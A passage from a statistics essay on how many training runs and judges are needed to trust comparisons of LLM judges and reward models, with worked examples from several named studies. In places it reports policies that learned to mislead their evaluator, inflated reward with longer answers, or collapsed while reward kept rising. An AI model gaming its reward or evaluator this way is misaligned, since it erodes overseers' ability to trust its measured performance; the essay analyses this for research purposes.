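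The first and last rows have the same number of wins but support different conclusions. Judging all criteria in one call scored higher on six results, by only 0.1 to 0.6 points, and scored lower on others by up to 3.9 points. The evidence that single-call judging trains worse policies is therefore stronger than the evidence for grades, although Zhang and colleagues describe its effect on the policies as limited.

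These intervals are approximate because they give equal weight to tests of different difficulty, and because the eight settings, built from two policies and two judge models, are not a random sample. They still show which patterns are too consistent to dismiss.

### The evidence for giving the verdict first

The claim that a judge should give its verdict before its critique has stronger support than the claim about grades. Zhang and colleagues compared giving the critique first, giving the verdict first and giving no critique. Verdict first had the highest mean in 10 of 16 results and tied for the highest, at the printed precision, in two more. If the three options were equally good and the results independent, each would have the highest mean about five times. The chance that any of the three would have the highest mean outright at least ten times is about 5%.

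The direct comparisons are more informative. Verdict first beats critique first in 12 of 16 results, loses in two and ties in two. A sign test that treats these results as independent gives a p-value of 0.01, while a test on the eight settings gives 0.07. Verdict first also has a higher average than no critique in all eight settings, but three of these leads are only 0.05 points, which rounding could explain. The average lead of 0.6 points has a p-value of 0.02, or about 0.06 after correction for the three possible pairs of options.

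Almost all of the advantage of verdict first over critique first comes from one judge model. With Qwen2.5-3B, verdict first scores higher in all eight results, by an average of 1.8 points. With the stronger GPT-OSS-20B, its average lead is 0.05 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then follow it. The data fit this explanation, but they support at most the claim that a small judge such as Qwen2.5-3B probably trains slightly better policies if it gives its verdict first.

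A separate experiment with a 7-billion-parameter policy adds little evidence. Putting the verdict before the critique scores 0.1 to 0.9 points higher on three of four tests but 3.5 points lower on the fourth, so its average is half a point lower. The scores are reported without standard deviations, and each is the highest from any validation checkpoint, which favours arms whose scores fluctuate more.

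### When every comparison uses the same reference arm

Zhang and colleagues compare every change with one reference protocol, in which the judge writes a critique before giving a true-or-false verdict on one criterion per call. All three comparisons use the same reference scores. If the reference runs in some setting happened to score 2 points too low, every alternative would look 2 points better there. That single error could then make all three alternatives appear to beat the reference, and the results would look like three separate findings.

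The study's largest differences are in the setting with the Qwen2.5-1.5B policy, the Qwen2.5-3B judge and science questions. On RaR-Science, the policy trained with the reference protocol scored 30.2, the lowest of the five. Those trained with all criteria judged at once, grades, no critique and verdict first scored 30.6, 33.3, 34.0 and 34.6. If all five protocols were equally good, the reference would come last one time in five. Treating the four comparisons as independent would wrongly put the chance at one in 16.

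The low reference score is unlikely to be due to chance. The pooled standard deviation of all 20 arms tested on RaR-Science is about 0.7 points, so with three runs per arm, the 4.4-point lead for verdict first would be more than seven standard errors. The reference protocol probably does work badly in this setting. But two of the general claims depend heavily on this setting. Without it, the average advantage falls from 0.7 to 0.4 points for grades and from 0.9 to 0.5 for verdict first.

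Comparing the alternatives with one another avoids the shared arm, but their prompts order the output differently. The published prompt for grades asks for the score before the explanation, while the reference prompt asks for the explanation first. If the judges followed these orders, the comparison between grades and true-or-false verdicts changed both the type of verdict and its position, so some of the apparent benefit of grades may come from giving the score first.

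The fairer comparison is between grades and true-or-false verdicts that also come first. With Qwen2.5-3B as the judge, grades do worse on all eight results, by an average of 1.5 points. With GPT-OSS-20B, they do better on seven of eight, by an average of 1.1 points. The gap between these two averages has a 95% interval of about 1.0 to 4.1 points, so the effect of grades appears to depend on the judge model. This analysis is post hoc and needs confirmation in new runs, but an effect that depends on the judge fits the results better than the claim that grades generally train better policies.

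A researcher who plans to compare several alternatives with one reference arm should give the reference extra runs. With k alternatives, the most precise design gives the reference about √k times as many runs as each alternative. For four alternatives and 30 total runs, that is ten runs for the reference and five for each alternative, instead of six for every arm. This lowers the variance of each difference by 10% and reduces the influence of chance in the reference arm on all four comparisons.

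### When single runs are convincing

Liu and colleagues don't mention repeat runs, but their main result is harder to attribute to chance than any of the protocol differences above. They built non-reasoning judges from Qwen3 models of four sizes, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and used each judge to train policies from three starting models. In all these runs, the judge's scores rose while the evaluator's scores eventually fell sharply. When reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters trained the same starting models, the evaluator's scores kept rising and ended very high.

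Large differences need few runs because ordinary variation rarely reverses them. If the true difference between two judges is Δ, the runs have a standard deviation of σ and the scores are normally distributed, the chance that one run of each puts the judges in the wrong order is

Φ( −Δ / (σ√2) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance is 24% when the difference is one standard deviation, 8% when it is two and 0.2% when it is four. One run per judge gives no estimate of σ, however, so a reader needs some other reason to believe that the difference is large compared with the noise.

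The evidence in this study comes from the consistency of its results. Both kinds of judge were tested at 4 and 8 billion parameters on three starting models, which gives six matched pairs of runs. The reasoning judge did better in all six. If the kind of judge made no difference, all six pairs would agree in one direction or the other 3% of the time. The non-reasoning judges also failed in all 12 combinations of judge size and starting model. If failures were independent and equally likely in every combination, a failure rate below 78% would produce 12 failures out of 12 less than 5% of the time.

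Another experiment comes close to repeating one arm. Liu and colleagues trained the Llama policy with the largest non-reasoning judge at five KL penalty strengths, including zero. These runs are not true repeats, because a stronger penalty could have prevented the failure. But all five failed in a similar way, which a lucky or unlucky seed can't easily explain.

The argument is weaker for reasoning judges as a class. Policies trained with the same judge share that judge's strengths and faults, so using three starting models doesn't triple the number of judges. The comparison is between two successful reasoning judges and four unsuccessful non-reasoning ones. There are only 15 ways to choose two judges from six, so an exact test that treats each judge as one observation can't give a p-value below 1/15, or about 0.067.

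Some reasoning judges also failed. Policies trained with the 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge declined, though less severely than those trained with its non-reasoning counterpart. Reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters failed when Liu and colleagues trained them only by reinforcement learning, without first teaching them to imitate the evaluator's written reasoning. Shorter reasoning produced weaker policies on average. The reasoning judges that worked were therefore those that were large enough and had learned from the evaluator's own long analyses.

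The study's most important limitation is that the winning policies had learned to mislead the evaluator, and repeating the runs would not fix this. The data show at most that judges made with this recipe train policies that GPT-OSS-120B scores much higher, not that those policies are better.

### Differences that still need repeat runs

Individual numbers from the study can be unreliable even though the direction of the results is consistent over many conditions. Liu and colleagues tested two of their Llama policies on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a strong model compares answers with those of a baseline model. One policy had trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge that scored answers one at a time, and the other with an 8-billion-parameter judge that compared them in pairs. They scored 89.6% and 90.8% respectively on 250 creative-writing prompts, but 39.1% and 86.2% on 500 harder prompts.

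The published intervals around these scores are at most ±2.6 points, but they can't include variation between training runs, because each policy comes from one run. The 1.2-point difference is no evidence that either judge is better. The 47-point difference between these two policies is certainly real, but it is less clear that the judges caused it, since the result also depends on which strategy each policy happened to learn.

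Two runs with the same judge could also make such discoveries at different steps, because a policy has to sample a strategy before training can reinforce it. With the reasoning judges, the evaluator's scores rose slowly until about step 700 to 1,000 and then climbed much faster. Liu and colleagues think the policies probably found effective strategies after enough exploration.

To see how this affects a comparison, suppose a policy scores 5 on the evaluator's scale before the jump and 8 after it, and the jump comes at step 850 on average, with a standard deviation of 150 steps.

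| Evaluation at step | Runs that have jumped | Mean score | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 5% | 5.1 | 0.6 |
| 850 | 50% | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 84% | 7.5 | 1.1 |
| 1,200 | 99% | 8.0 | 0.3 |

A researcher who stopped at step 600 would conclude that the judge hardly helps. At step 850, the result of a single run would depend largely on chance. By step 1,200, where Liu and colleagues' longest runs ended, the timing would matter very little. Their conclusion about final scores is therefore fairly safe, but showing that one reasoning judge works faster than another would require several runs of each.

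### Three points on a 30-problem test

Wang and colleagues used reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy, AceReason-Nemotron. The policy scored around 3 points higher on AIME 2025 when trained with the largest reward model than with the smallest. On programming tests, scores differed by less than 1 point across reward models. The paper describes no repeat runs for this comparison.

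AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so a 3-point gap corresponds to about one problem. The whole gap could come from a single problem that one policy nearly always solves and the other never does. Sampling noise is a smaller concern. The precision of the published scores is consistent with 64 answers per problem, or 1,920 in total, and with that many answers, sampling adds a standard deviation of at most 1.1 points to a policy's score.

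Variation between training runs is harder to rule out. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained the same policy with the 7-billion-parameter reward model under three sets of training settings, and the resulting policies scored 52.6, 53.2 and 51.2 on AIME 2025. These scores differ by up to 2 points with the same judge, although some of the difference may come from the settings. A training stage for programming also changed one model's AIME 2025 score by 1.6 points. Wang and colleagues attribute such changes on tests outside programming to normal variation between checkpoints and evaluations.

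How surprising a 3-point gap would be depends on the standard deviation between runs. The three scores above have a standard deviation of 1.0 point. GRPO runs of a different 7-billion-parameter model had a standard deviation of 1.4 points on AIME, and runs of a much smaller model had one of 2.0 points.

| Standard deviation between runs | Chance of a gap of 3 points or more between equally good judges |
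|---|---|
| 1.0 point | 3% |
| 1.4 points | 13% |
| 2.0 points | 29% |

A real advantage is plausible, but these data don't establish one. With a standard deviation of 1.4 points, five runs per reward model would give 80% power to detect a true 3-point difference. Even then, the result would apply only to the two reward models compared. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to size, but showing that would require several reward models of each size.

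The training settings may also have favoured the large reward model. Training with the small one was unstable, and three changes to the procedure extended stable training from 350 to 950 steps, while training with the large one was stable without them. The comparison by size used the same procedure for all reward models, so a small one might do better with its own best settings. For example, the policy trained with the small reward model rose from 46.6 to 50.8 on Arena-Hard with the changes, though its AIME 2025 score fell slightly.

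Wang and colleagues have better evidence for a difference in behaviour. With the 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy raised its reward by writing longer answers, and its Arena-Hard score dropped substantially when the benchmark corrected for style. With the 72-billion-parameter model, answer length stayed much more stable. The training curves show this difference over hundreds of steps, so the evidence doesn't depend on a single test score. The difference may still vary from run to run, but other researchers can look for this specific weakness with the same reward model.

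### Comparing a gap with the standard deviation

Ong and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model to recognise emotions, humour and intentions in videos and to respect preferences users had mentioned earlier in a conversation. In their method, the judge is a frozen copy of the starting model. It writes checks for evidence that would favour one answer over another, applies them to the video or conversation, and adds up the results. In one alternative, the same frozen model judges the answers directly, so these two arms compare two protocols with the same judge.

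Each method had three runs with different seeds. The new method had the highest mean on all four benchmarks. Ong and colleagues point out that three of its leads over the best alternative are larger than the standard deviation of either method: 3.6 points on sentiment, 4.5 on humour and 18.9 on user preferences.

Requiring the gap between two means to exceed both standard deviations is a much weaker standard than a significance test. If two methods are equally good and their scores are normally distributed, their three-run means will differ by that much in about 21% of comparisons. A t-test at the 5% level requires a gap of about 2.3 times the standard deviation if that is the same for both methods.

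The lead of 18.9 points would pass that test even if both methods had a standard deviation of 8 points. The smaller leads would pass only if the standard deviations were below about 2.0 points for humour and 1.6 for sentiment. The humour test set has only 224 clips, so a lead of 4.5 points is a difference of about ten clips. Ong and colleagues compare their method with whichever of the seven alternatives scored highest on each benchmark, which works against their method because the highest of several noisy means tends to be too high.

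On intentions, the new method scored 58.5 (standard deviation 1.6) and direct judging scored 57.3 (standard deviation 0.5). Ong and colleagues call the performance comparable because the difference is within one standard deviation. But the 95% interval for the difference runs from −2.4 to +4.7 points, so the data don't establish that the methods are equivalent, and the new one could be clearly better.

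The experiments on parts of the method use one run per version. In one, comparing answers in pairs scored 59.6 on intentions, and checking each answer separately scored 56.6. But the run with pairs was 1.1 points above the average of the method's three main runs. Measured from that average, the lead is 1.9 points instead of 3.0, which is about one standard error if both versions vary as much as the main runs did. In another experiment, writing new checks throughout training scored 77.8 on user preferences, while keeping the original checks scored 46.6. Seed variation would have to be extremely large to produce a 31-point gap, so even with one run per version, this is good evidence that updating the checks helps on that benchmark.

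## Ranking many judges and testing what predicts their success

Some studies train policies with five, nine or seventeen judges, either to find the best judge or to test whether a benchmark that takes little compute could have predicted it. Ranking the judges involves many comparisons, which makes it more likely that one will look best by chance. A test of a predictor counts each judge as one observation, so the sample is small even when the study uses a great deal of compute.

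### Why the top judge is partly the luckiest

With k judges there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs to compare, which is 10 pairs for five judges, 36 for nine and 136 for seventeen. If all the judges are equally good and a researcher tests every pair at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 29% with five judges and 57% with nine. Testing only the highest-scoring judge against the lowest-scoring one doesn't avoid the problem, because the researcher has picked the pair with the largest difference.

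The top judge's score is also too high on average, for the same reason that the best of several tuning trials is. Suppose the expected scores of nine judges have a standard deviation of 2 points, runs with the same judge have one of 3 points, and each judge gets one run. The top judge will then appear to be about 5.4 points above the average judge, but its true lead will be only about 1.6 points. If scores are normally distributed, the best estimate of a judge's true lead over the average is

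observed lead × σ²(judge) / ( σ²(judge) + σ²(run)/n )

where n is the number of runs per judge. With one run, this fraction is 4/13, so more than two thirds of the apparent lead is luck. With three runs per judge, the top judge appears 3.9 points above average and is really 2.2 points above.

### Holm's correction for five judges

Holm's correction keeps the chance of any false positive across a set of tests at or below 5%. The researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on. The procedure stops at the first p-value above its threshold, and neither that difference nor any after it counts as significant.

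Suppose judges A to E have mean scores of 68, 65, 64, 62 and 60, with five runs each and a pooled standard deviation of 3 points. The standard error of each difference is 3 × √(2/5), or 1.9 points, with 20 degrees of freedom. These are the five smallest of the ten p-values:

| Pair | Difference | p-value | Holm's threshold | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and E | 8 | 0.0004 | 0.0050 | yes |
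| A and D | 6 | 0.0049 | 0.0056 | yes |
| B and E | 5 | 0.016 | 0.0063 | no |
| A and C | 4 | 0.048 | 0.0071 | no |
| C and E | 4 | 0.048 | 0.0083 | no |

Without a correction, all five differences would count as significant. With it, only two do.

A researcher who needs fewer comparisons can use less strict thresholds. If a team already uses judge E and only wants to know which of the others beat it, it needs four tests, with thresholds of 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05. Judge A still passes, and so does judge B, because its p-value of 0.016 is below 0.0167. Bonferroni's simpler correction, which applies 0.0125 to all four tests, would have missed judge B. The team has to choose these four comparisons before it sees the scores.

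### An interval for each judge's rank

Listing judges by mean score overstates how certain their order is. The corrected tests give an interval for each judge's rank. A judge's best possible rank is one plus the number of judges that are significantly better, and its worst is the total number of judges minus the number that are significantly worse. In the example, judge A ranks between 1 and 3, judges B and C between 1 and 5, and judges D and E between 2 and 5. The data rule out D and E as the best judge but don't establish that A is.

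Real scores can give wide rank intervals too. *Preference Proxy Evaluations* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) used nine reward models to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct through direct preference optimisation (DPO) rather than reinforcement learning. DPO learns from a fixed set of answer pairs, each with one preferred and one rejected answer. Each reward model produced its own set by picking its preferred answers from 16 per prompt on 8,000 prompts. Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena compared the trained policies in blind pairs and cast 12,190 votes, some of them on three unaltered models. The votes yield a rating for each policy, on a scale where a 10-point lead means winning about 51.4% of comparisons.

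The rank intervals below treat two judges as different when their policies' published 95% intervals do not overlap. This is only a rough substitute for corrected tests.

| Reward model | Arena Score | 95% interval | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 1206 to 1226 | 1 to 4 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 1199 to 1219 | 1 to 4 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 | 1194 to 1212 | 1 to 5 |
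| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 | 1191 to 1209 | 1 to 5 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 | 1181 to 1198 | 3 to 8 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | 1166 to 1185 | 5 to 9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 | 1163 to 1182 | 5 to 9 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 | 1163 to 1182 | 5 to 9 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 | 1163 to 1180 | 6 to 9 |

Even these ranges are too narrow for a claim about the judges, because each reward model trained only one policy and the intervals include only the uncertainty from the votes. If a policy's score varied across training runs with a standard deviation of 10 points, the interval for the top policy would grow from ±10 to ±22, and its judge could rank anywhere from 1 to 8. No one has measured that standard deviation for these policies.

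### The sample size of a correlation

Frick and colleagues trained these policies mainly to test their benchmark. If a judge's benchmark score predicts the quality of the policy trained with it, a team can choose a judge without training any policies. The usual measure of how well the scores predict quality is the correlation coefficient r. If each judge is plotted as a point, with its score on one axis and its policy's quality on the other, r is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising line, 0 if there is no linear relationship and −1 if they lie exactly on a falling line.

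Each judge contributes one point, however many test questions or human votes went into it. An approximate 95% interval comes from Fisher's transformation:

z = ½ × ln( (1 + r)/(1 − r) ), with limits z ± 1.96/√(k − 3)

The researcher then converts both limits back into correlations. For nine judges and an observed correlation of 0.8, z is 1.10 and its limits are 0.30 and 1.90, so the interval for the correlation is 0.29 to 0.96.

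| Judges | Interval if r = 0.3 | Interval if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | −0.68 to 0.89 | −0.03 to 0.98 |
| 9 | −0.45 to 0.80 | 0.29 to 0.96 |
| 13 | −0.30 to 0.73 | 0.45 to 0.94 |
| 17 | −0.21 to 0.68 | 0.52 to 0.92 |
| 50 | 0.02 to 0.53 | 0.67 to 0.88 |

The two ends of such an interval differ greatly in practice. If benchmark scores and policy quality are normally distributed with correlation r, the judge with the higher benchmark score yields the better policy in 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π of random pairs. That is 59% of pairs at r = 0.29, only slightly better than guessing, and 91% at r = 0.96.

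The highest correlation that Frick and colleagues report is 0.80, for accuracy on human preferences when each reward model's score depends mainly on its weakest categories of prompts. The interval from 0.29 to 0.96 is too optimistic for this correlation.

One problem is selection. On the human preference data alone, they calculated correlations for 49 combinations of measure and prompt category. With nine judges and no true relationship, a single correlation would reach 0.8 about once in 200 attempts, but the highest of 49 independent correlations would reach it about one time in five. The 49 overlap heavily, so the actual chance is smaller, but the highest correlation is still likely to be too high.

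The nine reward models are also not independent, since three developers supplied two each. On difficult prompts, the published accuracies correlate at 0.71 with the Arena Scores. The correlation drops to 0.28 without the two Athene models, which have the highest accuracies and produced the best policies. The data may mostly show that Athene's developers make good reward models, rather than that accuracy predicts success among the others.

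### How run noise weakens a correlation

Suppose X is a judge's benchmark score and T is the expected score of the policies it trains. A researcher can't observe T, only the mean of n runs, Y = T + e, where e is the chance error of that mean. The error has variance σ²(run)/n and has nothing to do with the benchmark score. The covariance of X and Y is therefore the same as that of X and T, but the variance of Y is larger:

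variance of Y = σ²(judge) + σ²(run)/n

A correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, so

observed correlation = true correlation × √( σ²(judge) / ( σ²(judge) + σ²(run)/n ) )

This holds on average in large samples. Suppose again that the standard deviations are 2 points between judges and 3 points between runs. With one run per judge, a true correlation of 0.9 appears as about 0.50, and even a perfect predictor would reach just 0.55. The observed correlation for the same true value of 0.9 rises to about 0.68 with three runs per judge and 0.81 with ten. Errors in the benchmark scores weaken the correlation in the same way, although benchmarks usually have enough questions to keep these errors small.

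A weak correlation can therefore mean either that the benchmark is a poor predictor or that the runs are noisy, while a strong one is evidence that the runs are not very noisy. The nine Arena Scores have a standard deviation of about 17 points, and uncertainty in the votes explains very little of that spread. If runs varied by 10 points, a perfect predictor would reach a correlation of about 0.77 on average. The reported 0.80 suggests that the runs varied less than that, but with nine judges, runs that varied by 10 points could also have produced it by chance.

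Under the same formula, noise dominates if a researcher includes only judges with nearly equal expected scores, because σ(judge) is then small. Adding one terrible judge greatly increases σ(judge) and can produce a high correlation, but that correlation is little evidence that the benchmark can separate good judges from one another.

### Five studies of what predicts a good judge

Four more recent studies trained policies with reinforcement learning to test a predictor. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced CARB, a benchmark on which a judge must pick the culturally appropriate answer from four. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge's reasons matter as well as its verdicts. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges recognise answers that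 suit a particular user. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) redefined accuracy so that errors unlikely to harm training don't count.

| Study | Judges | Runs per judge | Best or typical correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.29 to 0.96 |
| Zhang, Chen and colleagues | 17 | not given with the results | above 0.77 | 0.47 to 0.91 at 0.77 |
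| Lai and colleagues | 7 | apparently 1 | 0.947 | 0.68 to 0.99 |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | apparently 1 | 0.371 (ranks) | −0.6 to 0.9 |
| Shang and colleagues | 13 | 3 | below 0.4 (ranks) | −0.2 to 0.8 at 0.4 |

None of the five papers reports an interval for its correlations, so the last column is calculated from the number of judges. Lai and colleagues don't state how many judges they used, but their published scores reproduce five of their six correlations if we assume seven judges and an average score of about 54.8 for the one policy whose average they didn't publish.

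All of these studies claim that one predictor is better than another. Separate intervals for the two correlations can't test such a claim, because both correlations use the same policies. If one policy happens to turn out well, both change. A test for dependent correlations, such as Williams' test, takes this into account:

t = (r₁ − r₂) × √( (k − 1)(1 + r₁₂) / ( 2D(k − 1)/(k − 3) + r̄²(1 − r₁₂)³ ) )

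Here r₁ and r₂ are the two predictors' correlations with policy quality, r̄ is their average, r₁₂ is the correlation between the predictors themselves, and D = 1 − r₁² − r₂² − r₁₂² + 2r₁r₂r₁₂. The test has k − 3 degrees of freedom. A given difference between r₁ and r₂ is stronger evidence when the two predictors are closely related, because they then agree on most judges and a difference that large is less likely to arise by chance.

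### One judge behind a large difference

Lai and colleagues report the most striking contrast, between two ways of scoring judges that write out reasons before choosing the better of two answers. Ordinary accuracy counts correct choices, while the stricter "fidelity score" counts only correct choices whose reasons match a reference explanation, as assessed by Gemini 3 Pro. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, the trained policies' average score on eight benchmarks had a correlation of 0.366 with the judges' accuracy and 0.947 with their fidelity.

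Williams' test on the seven judges gives t = 2.5 with four degrees of freedom (p ≈ 0.07). The difference between the correlations is almost 0.6, but the result is suggestive, not significant.

Nearly all of that difference comes from RRM-32B, a judge that chose correctly 74.7% of the time, about as often as Qwen3-14B (74.1%). But its reasons did not match the reference in 59% of its correct choices, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. The policy trained with it had its benchmark scores collapse while the reward kept rising. Without this judge, the correlations are 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for fidelity, and the p-value for the difference is about 0.6.

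RRM-32B belongs in the data because a judge that chooses correctly for bad reasons and then trains a bad policy is exactly what the fidelity score should detect. But it is only one case, apparently from one training run. Testing whether poor reasons explain the bad policy would take several more judges with good accuracy and poor reasons, preferably from different developers. The other six judges help little because they come from only two starting models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. Two of the six were also trained to match reference explanations, so their higher fidelity scores and better policies could both come from that training.

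### An advantage that probably survives

Zhang, Chen and colleagues compared the most judges and provide the best evidence that one benchmark predicts policy quality better than another. They used GRPO to train the same 8-billion-parameter model with each of 17 reward models, then tested the resulting policies on multilingual questions about culture. The reward models' CARB scores explained more than 60% of the variance in policy quality (r² > 0.6), while their scores on M-RewardBench, a translated version of a general benchmark, explained less than 10%.

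Those figures correspond to correlations of at least 0.77 and at most 0.32. The result of Williams' test also depends on the correlation between the two benchmarks' scores across the 17 judges, which the results don't include. The p-value would be about 0.08 if that correlation were zero, 0.05 if it were 0.3, and 0.02 if it were 0.5. Both benchmarks measure how well judges choose between answers, so a correlation of at least 0.3 is plausible, and CARB's advantage is probably real for this starting model and these tests.

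CARB, a benchmark about culture, predicted results on cultural tests better than a general benchmark did. This result does not establish that CARB would also be better at predicting mathematics scores, or even cultural knowledge in a policy with a different starting model.

### Rankings of six judges

Ma and colleagues use PPO to train a small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, with six reward models. Their claim is based on Spearman's rank correlation (the ordinary correlation calculated on ranks) between benchmark scores and policy quality, which is 0.371 for their benchmark and 0.029 and 0.143 for two earlier ones. If a benchmark had no relationship to policy quality, a rank correlation at least as far from zero as 0.371 would occur in about half of studies with six reward models. Significance at the 5% level would require a correlation of at least 0.886.

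Another of their measures, NDCG, is 0.93, compared with 0.66 and 0.70, but this is less convincing than it seems because NDCG gives most of its weight to the top of the ranking. With six judges, any ranking that puts the right judge first scores at least 0.90, regardless of the order of the other five, and a random ranking puts the right judge first one time in six. The benchmark correctly ranked InternLM2-7B first. But it ranked InternLM2-1.8B last, and the policy trained with that judge came second, with twice the score of the third.

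Ma and colleagues argue that their rankings are statistically robust because they measured each judge's benchmark accuracy on 767 to 1,074 pairs of answers per subject area, which gives intervals of about ±3 points. This is another case of false replication, because the correlation still has only six observations.

Training also seems to have been unstable. The policy trained with an 8-billion-parameter Skywork judge scored 0.36 on lifestyle questions but 0.04 on art and 0.02 on society, below the starting model's 0.12 and 0.14. If a second run had done as well in all three areas as this one did on lifestyle, the judge would have moved from fourth place to first, and the rank correlation would have risen from 0.37 to 0.60. One run could therefore change the correlation as much as the choice of benchmark did.

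### Ignoring errors that do little harm

Shang and colleagues start from the observation that training usually makes answers that score below the policy's average less likely. Suppose a judge gives a bad answer 0.3 and a good one 0.2, but the policy's answers average 0.5. Ordinary accuracy counts this as an error. The policy will nevertheless learn to avoid the bad answer, so the wrong order may do no harm. Harm-aware accuracy counts a judgment as correct if

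highest score of a rejected answer < max( score of the preferred answer, average score of the policy's answers )

The measure depends on the policy, so the same judge can have a different accuracy for each starting model. Shang and colleagues prove, for a simplified policy, that some of a judge's errors speed up training. For example, scoring a mediocre answer too low can keep the policy from settling on that answer before it finds a better one.

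To test the measure, they trained four language models with 13 reward models, with three runs for each combination (156 in total). They used RLOO as the training algorithm and a separate reward model as a proxy for the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually had a higher rank correlation with the gain in true reward than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative.

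Averaging three runs makes noise a less likely explanation for these weak correlations than it would be with single runs. The improvement over ordinary accuracy remains uncertain. Even if harm-aware accuracy had been the better predictor for all four language models, a sign test would give a p-value of 0.125, and the four comparisons aren't independent because they share the same 13 judges. The evidence from one language model would also be weak. For example, if the two measures correlated at 0.35 and 0.20 with policy quality and at 0.9 with each other, Williams' test with 13 judges would give a p-value above 0.2. The theory gives a reason to expect an improvement, but Shang and colleagues describe robust evaluation of reward models as an open problem.

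### More judges or more runs

A team with enough compute for 36 runs could train one policy with each of 36 judges, or six policies with each of six judges. The table compares such designs, assuming a true correlation of 0.9 and standard deviations of 2 points between judges and 3 points between runs. Power is the approximate chance of finding a correlation significantly different from zero. The last column gives the standard error of the difference between two judges.

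| Design | Expected correlation | Power | Standard error for one pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 judges, 1 run each | 0.50 | 88% | 4.2 |
| 18 judges, 2 runs each | 0.62 | 80% | 3.0 |
| 12 judges, 3 runs each | 0.68 | 70% | 2.4 |
| 9 judges, 4 runs each | 0.72 | 60% | 2.1 |
| 6 judges, 6 runs each | 0.77 | 42% | 1.7 |

More judges make a better test of whether a benchmark predicts anything, although the observed correlation is smaller. Lucky and unlucky runs largely cancel out over 36 points, and each new judge adds information about the relationship. More runs with the same six judges make those six points more precise but leave the sample at six. The advantage of more judges assumes that they really differ, since 36 checkpoints from two developers would be closer to a sample of two.

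With only one run per judge, the team can't tell how much noise has weakened the correlation. A good compromise is to train with 30 judges and repeat the run for six of them, chosen at random. The repeats give an estimate of σ(run), which the team can use to correct the correlation. In the example with 36 judges, dividing the observed 0.50 by 0.55 recovers the true 0.9. The interval needs the same correction, which widens it from 0.21–0.71 to about 0.37–1, so the corrected estimate is no more certain than the original.

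A claim about a particular pair of judges needs the opposite design, because running the other 34 judges doesn't reduce the random error in one judge's score. With one run each, the standard error of the difference between two judges is 4.2 points, more than most real differences in this example. Even a benchmark with a true correlation of 0.9 would misorder about one in seven random pairs, and it would do worse for judges with similar scores.

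Separate studies can provide some evidence about which of two judges is better. Frick and colleagues' policy trained with InternLM2-7B scored 31 points higher than the one trained with InternLM2-20B, and in Ma and colleagues' PPO experiment InternLM2-7B came first and InternLM2-20B last. The studies used different starting models, training methods and evaluators, so their agreement makes it plausible that the smaller judge is generally better. But two single-run results can't show how large its advantage is or how often it would disappear.

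A team that wants to find the best of many judges can combine the two designs. It trains one policy with each judge, keeps the three or four judges with the best results, and then trains several new policies with each of those. The final comparison should use only the new runs, just as it should after tuning.
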